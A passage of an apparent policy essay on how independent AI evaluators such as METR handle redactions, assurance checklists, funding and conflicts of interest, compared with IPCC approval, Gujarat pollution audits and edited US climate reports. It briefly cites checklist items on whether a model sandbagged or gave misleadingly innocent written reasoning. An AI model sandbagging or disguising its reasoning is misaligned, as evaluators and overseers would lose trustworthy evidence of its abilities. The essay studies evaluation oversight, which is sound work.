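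A redaction can therefore be both material and justified. Here the public had to take a good deal on trust. It relied on METR, which had not been able to verify the estimate directly either. METR had only what Anthropic gave it, which was some information on the method and a check against the model's scores on a programming benchmark.

The wording of the fourth test is also flawed. Read literally, it covers only disagreements, but the compute estimate supported a point on which METR and Anthropic agreed. The test would therefore have missed the most important redaction in the report. METR disclosed that redaction anyway, and it used better wording in its November 2026 review, where it asked whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information.

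In March, METR (2026) again applied four criteria to five redactions in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and said it would have labelled one of them differently. The disagreement was minor, but it shows that an evaluator working under these terms can publicly criticise a redaction.

### Checking what the company tells the evaluator

The four tests deal with evidence that the evaluator has seen. They can't reveal evidence that the developer never handed over, or answers that were wrong. For this METR used an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on. METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why, as it had done with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

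- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds.
- Anthropic had not observed the model sandbagging at any point in training, and had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- There was no known reason to think that the model's written reasoning was misleadingly innocent.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
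- Anthropic had not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

A checklist makes omissions harder to excuse, because a company can no longer say that nobody asked about a problem, and denying one that exists would be a false statement. The checklist can also prompt a company to check its own records, which is how the error about training pressure was found. But METR could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

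METR also asked Anthropic to share the completed checklist internally, so that staff could spot mistakes in the company's answers. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had completed one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

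One interview is very weak evidence about a company of Anthropic's size, though the method seems sound. The two checks interfere with each other, because once the answers circulate, more employees will have read them before being interviewed. An evaluator that wants both should probably do the interviews first.

Much of the effect of such a review happens before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, partly by rewriting its report. These fixes are a benefit of private exchange, but they also mean the public saw a milder review than METR first wrote. The public can judge the change only because METR gave the numbers.

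### No outsider decides what is confidential

Critics of the bargain object that the developer judges its own redactions. Under the October 2026 terms, Anthropic decides whether a passage fits one of the sensitive categories. A developer can label a passage accurately and still hide something embarrassing, since rivals would often like to know about weaknesses in a company's systems or methods.

Supporters can reply that the evaluator has read the redacted passage and may say that a finding depended on it. A developer whose evaluators keep reporting that their main conclusions rest on hidden evidence will lose credibility. But this deters developers only if evaluators complain, and confidentiality rules limit how they can do so. In its account of how it protects companies' information, METR quotes a staff policy, "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info," which has some exceptions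 for official communications. The policy makes sense, because even a hint can give away a secret. It also means that if a redaction statement is too mild, the staff who know that can't easily correct it in public.

A dispute in Britain has tested the arrangement. On 27 November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked for the full text of METR's heavily redacted assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), writing that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but accepting that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), recognising the case for not publishing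 the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White's reasons are about what competitors would learn, and they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Leaks are a fair worry, since every extra copy gives thieves another target. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A parliamentary committee may also struggle to assess technical evidence about training methods.

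A technical regulator would be a better recipient of the full report. It could hold the report under a legal duty of secrecy, compare it with the public version, and state publicly whether the redaction statement was accurate. Without that last step, officials would be better informed but the public would know no more than before.

A neutral arbiter could settle disputes before publication. The developer and the evaluator would choose one at the start, when they agree on the categories of sensitive information. If they later disagreed about a passage, the developer would name the category and the evaluator would explain why readers needed the information. The arbiter would read the passage and, within perhaps a week, uphold the cut, reject it or propose a substitute. For the effective-compute estimate, a substitute might be a range wide enough to be of little use to a rival but narrow enough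 to show that the growth was modest. Substitutes would not be entirely new to Anthropic, which drafted replacement text for its own redactions in 2025. The arbiter could also publish how many disputes it heard and how it ruled, giving outsiders some idea of how often developers overreach.

Developers would have good reason to resist a binding ruling, because a mistaken one could permanently expose a trade secret. A weaker arbiter could only publish its opinion that a cut was unjustified. The developer would keep its secret, but it would no longer be the only party deciding whether the information was a trade secret. Developers probably wouldn't voluntarily accept more than that. Anthropic has an early opportunity to offer this arrangement. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence.

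## The case for line-by-line government approval

People who want evaluators to have the final word and people who accept redactions with public notice agree that the party under evaluation should not negotiate the findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lets interested parties negotiate. Its member governments, whose own policies are at stake, must agree on each sentence of a report's summary before it is published. Several scientists who have run the process think this requirement is one of its strengths.

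The IPCC assesses published climate research and does none of its own. Hundreds of scientists, most of them unpaid, carry out the assessments in cycles of about seven years. Three groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a report of more than 1,000 pages and condenses it into a *summary for policymakers* of about 30. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation, authors know that few people besides reviewers, colleagues and students will read a whole chapter. Ministers and climate negotiators use the summary, so governments fight over its wording.

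### Acceptance, adoption and approval

In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

| Level | How governments examine the text | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | As a whole, without discussing each line | The full reports of the working groups |
| Adoption | Section by section, roughly a page or less at a time | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the groups' findings |
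| Approval | Line by line | Summaries for policymakers |

When governments accept a full report, they agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The cover must state that the report was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

Under the rules, approval means only that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report. A government that approves a sentence hasn't promised to act on it.

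### How a sentence wins approval

A sentence in the 2007 summary on cutting emissions stated that nuclear power supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2005. It projected that this share could reach 18% in 2030 if emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide cost up to $50, though safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. Under the 2013 rules, a sentence like this would first appear in a draft summary, for which the working group's two co-chairs are responsible. Usually two authors from each chapter help them write it. Governments have some influence even before this, because they agree on the report's outline and nominate many of the candidates from whom the group's elected officers choose the authors.

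Governments and outside experts receive the draft summary at the same time, along with the second draft of the chapters. They have at least eight weeks to comment, and each government sends a single set of comments. The authors revise the draft, and governments then send a final round of written comments. The authors have about two weeks to deal with these, and delegates may not see the result until a day or even an hour before the approval session opens.

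At the session, staff project the sentence onto a screen. Authors from the relevant chapter sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Any member government can propose a change. Observers can speak too. *IPCC 58th Session*, by the Quaker United Nations Office, reports that the office made 24 interventions at one meeting. But governments can reach consensus without the observers' agreement. If a delegate asked for a stronger warning about nuclear waste, the authors would judge whether the chapter supported it.

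The rules give authors little formal power and provide only that the lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary matches the main report. In practice, authors can refuse a change that would misrepresent the chapters. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, explains in *Governmental Approval* that governments generally can't change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

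If a few delegations still object, the chair can send them and the authors to a *huddle*, an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A dispute among many delegations goes to a *contact group*, which meets in a separate room and is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The authors check the chapter, consult colleagues and suggest new wording, while delegates may phone a minister for instructions. The sentence then returns to the full session, where delegations can object again.

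Governments reach consensus when nobody asks for the floor. If they can't agree, they may delete the disputed sentence, or keep it and record the disagreement. The IPCC's principles require that differing views "be explained and, upon request, recorded". The nuclear sentence survived with a footnote saying that Austria could not agree with it. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, used this example in a talk (Skea 2025, in *Aspiring to consensus*). Governments generally dislike being named in the summary and ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead, so the threat of a footnote puts some pressure on a lone objector.

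Authors can refuse to include a false sentence, but they can't make governments keep a true one unless they threaten to resign. Their check is therefore weak against two of the edits in the invented cyberattack case, the softened sentence and the omission. The softened sentence may still be consistent with the chapter, and the omission leaves no sentence to check.

Once an IPCC working group has approved its summary, the full panel can't change it. Apart from minor editing, the lead authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. Negotiated wording can therefore end up in the scientists' own text, but the changes should be small if the authors have done their job during the session. The IPCC also publishes the earlier drafts, so anyone can compare them.

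### Why its defenders want governments involved

The main argument for approval is that it gives governments ownership of the report. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's leadership, also credit approval sessions with creating shared ownership of climate science. Scientists writing alone might produce a bolder summary, but any government could dismiss it as the authors' opinion. A government will find this harder to do in climate treaty negotiations if it had the chance to object to each sentence and accepted them all.

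De Pryck criticizes other aspects of line-by-line approval but says government endorsement is undeniably one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high legitimacy among policymakers. The UN Environment Programme and the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity have copied the procedure.

But a government can still distance itself from a summary it has approved. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal that the UN climate conference "welcome" the report. The American position was consistent with the IPCC's definition of approval. Even so, the United States had accepted that the summary was faithful to the chapters, so it could not easily accuse its writers of distorting the science. Approving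 a summary seems to make the findings harder for a government to attack, even though it does not commit the government to them.

Defenders also argue that approval makes authors write better. Field, who co-chaired the working group on the effects of climate change, called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* because scientists get to test their explanations on the people who will use them. Authors who expect delegates to challenge every line also have a strong reason to know where each claim comes from. De Pryck reports that authors and IPCC officials check beforehand that each statement rests on traceable reasoning, and that most government comments make the summary clearer. *Changing climate change* describes authors who learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide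 that people can emit before warming passes a given level. They prepared their chapter with those objections in mind. De Pryck points out that anticipating objections can also lead to self-censorship, because authors learn which statements a government will not tolerate.

Government reviewers sometimes catch errors. A 2007 IPCC report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in *Climate change assessments* (2010) and found that the IPCC authors had not carefully considered two expert comments on the passage. India's government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to cite a source or delete it. They shortened and reworded that part of the summary, but the error stayed in the full report. India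 commented in writing before the approval session, so the example supports letting governments comment on drafts more than it supports requiring their consent.

Finally, defenders can point out that governments negotiate only the summary. Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. A reader who suspects that governments weakened a sentence can follow its reference to the chapter. Some political influence on a summary may be tolerable if readers can compare the summary with a much longer text that governments did not negotiate. Defenders don't have to rely on the stronger claim by John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, that no wording in the summaries had changed for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists have increasingly challenged that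 claim.

### The InterAcademy Council's qualified support

The InterAcademy Council surveyed people familiar with the IPCC, and line-by-line approval drew more concerns and suggestions than any other part of the process. Most respondents agreed that government support was important, but many worried that delegates had political motives for reinterpreting findings at the last minute. In response, the reviewers said that governments' opposing agendas "might cancel each other out" and that the co-chairs and authors could reject changes that contradicted the report. They did not measure how well either safeguard worked.

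The reviewers also described practical weaknesses. Sessions commonly end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people who can go without sleep. An author may have to contradict a delegate from their own government, which is especially awkward if that government is also their employer. The reviewers suggested that governments could approve the summary a section at a time, partly to leave less room for political interference, but formally recommended only that governments submit written comments before the session. The IPCC (2011) added a round of written comments to its rules, saying this clarified current practice, and kept line-by-line approval.

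### When approval can protect findings

The argument that political agendas cancel out requires that many governments with opposed interests can take part. According to *The Politics of Approval*, an average of 111 governments have attended the sessions that approve the summary of the Synthesis Report, but most countries sent a single delegate, who can't be in two contact groups at once. About 30 governments did most of the talking during the latest completed assessment. India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the European Union and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions. These governments disagree about enough issues that it is hard for one of them to slant a summary. Their disagreements protect less against vagueness, because two governments that dislike a sentence for opposite reasons may both be willing to delete it.

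The authors have to be able to reject false statements, and governments must face some consequence for overruling them. The full report has to be public, or readers can't tell what the summary left out. Someone outside the negotiation also has to report on it. For the IPCC, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent reporting service, does much of this reporting. Its *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) covered an online session in which about 300 delegates spent 11 meeting days approving one summary. The Bulletin's reporters name countries that speak in the full session but not those that speak in huddles or contact groups, where the hardest bargaining happens.

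Even with all of this in place, approval is too slow for most AI evaluations. In late 2025, governments still could not agree on a timetable for the next reports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that many wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study them before approval.

Suppose the developer in the invented cyberattack case has the right to approve the report on its own system, and wants to replace "the safeguard is inadequate" with "there is room to strengthen the safeguard". In a negotiation like the IPCC's, a government worried about attacks on its hospitals could insist on the original wording. In an ordinary publication review, only the evaluator is there to defend that wording, and the evaluator may depend on the developer for access to the next model.

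The evaluator can still refuse to sign a false statement, so there is still some check on accuracy. But if the two sides can't agree, there may be no report, which could suit the developer. Governments that fail to approve an IPCC summary, by contrast, put years of work they commissioned at risk. Readers of an AI evaluation rarely have a full text to compare with the published one, since the evidence is often confidential. No outside reporter attends the review, so readers learn about it only from the two parties.

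A single government that approves its own institute's report has a similar problem, because everyone with a say over the text may answer to the same minister. Approval by several governments with competing interests would come closer to the IPCC's conditions, but it would suit a periodic review of the research better than a test of one model before release.

Having developers commit themselves to findings would still be useful. A company that had accepted in writing that its safeguard was inadequate would struggle to advertise it as effective a month later. But developers can make that commitment without controlling the report's text. The evaluator could ask the developer to state whether it agrees with each main finding and why, then publish the answers beside the report.

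## The case for separating evaluators from those who pay and appoint them

A developer can accept every limit on editing, let a damaging report appear in full, and then give the next contract to someone else, and other evaluators will notice. Supporters of *structural separation* think the threat of losing work can shape a report before anyone reviews the draft, so they want to stop developers from choosing, paying or dismissing their own evaluators.

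Brundage and colleagues make this argument for AI. They say payment should never depend on an auditor's results, but that this rule isn't enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They did not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

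Their paper also grades audits on four *AI Assurance Levels*. At level 1, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all leading AI systems and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

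The levels describe how much an auditor has to rely on the company's word. They don't remove the auditor's own reasons to be lenient, and deeper access may add to those reasons by giving the auditor more to lose.

### What a frank report costs the evaluator

In the invented cyberattack case, suppose the evaluator hopes for another contract from the same developer, worth $2 million. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing that contract if it writes that there is "room to strengthen the safeguard", and a 40% chance if it writes that the safeguard is "inadequate". The expected cost of the frank report is the added chance of losing the contract times the contract's value:

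(0.40 − 0.10) × $2,000,000 = $600,000

The prospect of losing future work can influence an evaluator even if the developer never threatens it. Other developers may also avoid an evaluator with a reputation for harshness. If four of them offer contracts worth $2 million each, and each becomes 5 percentage points less likely to hire the evaluator, it loses another $400,000 in expected revenue.

If an independent body assigns evaluators by lot, an evaluator's chance of getting the next evaluation is the same whatever it writes, so its findings don't affect its expected income. This is true only if the lottery covers all the developers the evaluator wants to work with, and if a developer has nothing else to offer, such as a job.

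### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Disclosure is the least demanding reform. Before an evaluation starts, each member of the team reports any jobs, shares, donations or family ties that connect them to the developer or its rivals. The evaluator takes people with serious conflicts off the project and publishes the remaining ties with its report. The evaluator could still lose $600,000 by being frank, but readers can take that risk into account.

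When the research group Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had funded it. The benchmark consists of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged the funding only around then. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch AI should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

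The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The released model was not the one from December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. But a sponsor can have influence without editing anything. OpenAI had paid for the test on which it reported a record score, and its contract had delayed disclosure of its sponsorship.

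Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, now publishes this kind of information. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. In other professions, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees typically counts as a threat to independence. Donations from individuals differ from client fees, and Transluce refuses any funding that comes with editorial control, but 32% is still a large share. The figures also cover only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so they would omit someone who had left a month earlier with a large shareholding.

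A *cooling-off period* goes further than disclosure. For a fixed time, it bars former employees of a developer from evaluating it, or former evaluators from taking a job there. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions. Where a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have an interest in a flexible rule, although the shortage of experts is real.

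The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce, METR and six other organisations founded in December 2025, publishes minimum conditions for independent evaluations under the name AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its checklist only requires evaluators to say whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* is stricter and asks authors about the previous 48 months.

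Bak-Coleman found an example in METR's disclosures for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Readers could at least learn of the talks, but a cooling-off rule would have made the evaluator choose between the assessment and the job.

An evaluator's ties to a rival can bias a report against the developer being assessed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI made Goodfire an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire because of it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, readers could suspect Goodfire of bias if it published a harsh report on OpenAI, even an accurate one.

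### Paying from a common fund and assigning by lot

Even with disclosure and cooling-off periods, the developer still decides who gets the next contract. With a common fund, each developer contributes under a formula, such as a small percentage of its spending on computing power, and the fund, rather than the developer, pays evaluators a fixed fee. If five developers each need four evaluations a year costing $2 million each, the fund needs $40 million a year, or an average of $8 million from each developer.

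Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, regulators or business customers could pay evaluators. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. However, an insurer covers losses only up to a policy's limit, so it has less reason to pay for evidence about a catastrophe that would far exceed that limit.

With a fund alone, a developer could still pick the most agreeable evaluator and have the fund pay the bill. Assignment by a third body would prevent that. It could work like this:

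1. An independent body keeps a list of qualified evaluators and the subjects each one is competent to test.
2. When an evaluation is due, the body removes evaluators with conflicts of interest and draws one of the rest at random.
3. The developer may object on listed grounds, such as a tie to a rival that the body missed. Expecting a harsh report is not one of them.
4. The fund pays the fixed fee when the evaluator delivers its report, whatever the report concludes.
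5. Only the assigning body can dismiss the evaluator, and the developer's opinion of the report has no effect on the next draw.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants but not others.

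The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants entered the reformed system, and the other 240 stayed in the existing one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
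| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well readings matched the checks |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of the ordinary plants without telling the auditors that this might happen. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the engineers'.

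Plants in the reformed system then began to pollute less. A separate survey took pollution samples from 408 plants about six months after the last audits, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

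Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when a plant could not hire or drop them, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

Accreditation and rotation, both common proposals for AI, had not been enough to make audits reliable under the ordinary system. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

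The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, and the invented evaluator shows why. Suppose someone checks one report in five, and a softened finding, if caught, costs the evaluator $1 million in lost work. The expected penalty for softening is then $200,000, less than the $600,000 cost of being frank, so softening still pays. Assigning evaluators by lot removes the $600,000 cost, so the same check then makes honesty the better choice.

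Credit ratings show a similar pattern. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charges issuers and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charges issuers plausibly had more business at stake. This is expected, because an agency risks losing more by being frank when the contract is worth more. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways. The same incentive may partly explain why company-sponsored drug trials tend to report favourable results, a pattern that standard checks for bias did not explain.

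The Gujarat scheme is a good guide for AI tests that produce a score, because a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests if the developer kept a frozen copy of the model. It is a poorer guide for broad judgements about risk. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment had multiple plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. If evaluators earned more for matching a second opinion on questions like these, an evaluator who was right could earn less. More honest reports may also have less effect in AI, because the Gujarat plants were responding to a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

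### An auditor of auditors, or a separate agency

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee the evaluators, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would write standards, subject to government approval, and accredit evaluators who met them. It would then re-examine finished evaluations, and evaluators whose work fell short could lose their accreditation.

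American companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the PCAOB. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the 2002 law did not require it. A similar body for AI would make it riskier for evaluators to soften their reports, but would not reduce what they stood to lose by being frank. If it checked one report in five, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the $600,000 in the invented case. Losing accreditation might well cost an evaluator that much, so the model could work, but only if the body was willing to withdraw accreditation from evaluators that developers liked.

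If a separate public agency evaluates AI systems, the developer has no say in appointing the evaluators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, which also houses the aviation regulator. A 1974 law made it fully independent because its investigators might have to criticise the regulator. Congress funds the board, and airlines can't choose or dismiss its investigators. The board names a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines lend specialists to help establish the facts, but these specialists take no part in deciding the cause.

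An agency like this would be better suited to investigating AI incidents than to running routine tests. A law would specify which incidents developers had to report. The agency would then demand logs and interview staff. The developer's engineers would explain how the system worked but would not help write the conclusions. Testing every model before release would require far more staff and much faster work. An agency also depends on politicians for its budget and leadership, which creates other risks.

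### The dispute over METR's independence

For now, AI evaluators manage these problems through their own policies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It could probably survive financially if any one developer stopped working with it.

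Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that money is only part of what makes evaluators dependent on AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies, citing as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

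Gyges also quotes METR's statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail the same test. METR has about 35 staff to examine a company of thousands. It also accepts free use of AI models from developers, which is worth a great deal of money even if METR would never sell it.

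The criticism of METR's donors is less convincing. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive works there. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a three-year, $10 million gift to RAND for an AI evaluation project called Canary. METR had announced its own funding for Canary in 2024, so a link is plausible. But the record doesn't mention METR, and Gyges admits having no proof that the donor intended the money for METR. Even if METR received all of it, METR has much larger funding commitments.

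*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That timing would satisfy a rule covering only current posts, but a cooling-off rule would also cover the months before and after an investigation. In METR's defense, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

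METR once described its role more modestly than Amodei did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Much of Gyges's complaint is therefore about how Anthropic presented METR.

METR's record also counts in its favour. It disclosed the social ties that Gyges quotes, publicly disagreed with one of Anthropic's redactions, and concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done none of this. But these reports probably did Anthropic little harm. They don't show what METR would write if a frank finding could stop a major product launch, or how Anthropic would respond. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR could do this without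 a new law or a common fund, and the review would help settle whether the social ties are as serious as Gyges believes.

Anthropic has set its own criteria for independence, which say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It used these criteria to choose METR, the biological-risk specialists SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. An evaluator whose staff work at Anthropic's desks and on its equipment arguably depends on it operationally.

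### What separation would cost

At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of leading AI systems from outside the companies. Evaluators also specialise, so a draw for a particular test might include only one or two names. The developer still could not drop an evaluator it disliked, but it would often know in advance which one it would get.

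Strict rules on shareholdings would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, and would have the rest of the team disclose theirs.

Assigned evaluators may also learn less than those a developer chooses. The lottery protects their future work, but they still need the developer's help to complete the current evaluation. Anthropic voluntarily showed METR evidence it considered too sensitive to publish, but it had chosen METR and worked with it for a year. A developer forced to accept an unwelcome evaluator could answer questions slowly, hand over the minimum and mark everything as secret.

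Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms on access and quick mediation of disputes. They also propose a rule that financial auditors already use, which is to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the cyberattack case, suppose the developer says the safeguard failed to load in some of the successful runs but won't provide the logs. Under this rule, the evaluator would keep the score at 14 out of 20 and tell readers why.

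These costs have to be weighed against the risk that a legal duty to undergo evaluation can create a market for lenient evaluators unless the law also specifies who appoints them. Gujarat's plants needed an outside report, and many bought a cheap one with the findings they wanted. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

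A cheaper arrangement would let developers keep the embedded evaluators they have chosen, while an independent body assigned a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the scored tests. This would need far fewer experts than full assignment and would preserve existing access. As with the PCAOB model, the penalty for softening a result would have to be large, because the first evaluator could still lose its contract over an unfavourable one. The arrangement also wouldn't help much with open-ended judgements, on which the two evaluators might honestly disagree.

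## Altered US agency reports and whether the edits changed the findings

Letting people with a stake in a report approve it does little harm if they mostly tidy the prose, but if they change the conclusions, readers get different findings from the ones the evaluator reached. Developers' edits to AI evaluations are hard to study because the drafts stay private. Edits to US agency reports are better documented because Congress, inspectors and journalists have obtained drafts from before and after political officials worked on them.

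### White House edits to a climate research plan

In July 2003 the administration of George W. Bush published a ten-year plan for federal climate research, the *Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program*. Federal agencies and several White House offices, including the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), commented on the drafts. The CEQ's chief of staff, Philip Cooney, was a lawyer who had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, most recently as leader of its climate team.

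The House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) draws on about 27,000 pages of White House documents. Over four rounds of drafts, the committee's staff counted at least 181 edits by Cooney and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, that exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty. They counted at least 113 more that played down the human role in warming, which makes 294. Dozens of each kind reached the published plan. Here are two changes from the drafts:

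| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas." | "Warming temperatures may also affect Arctic land areas." |
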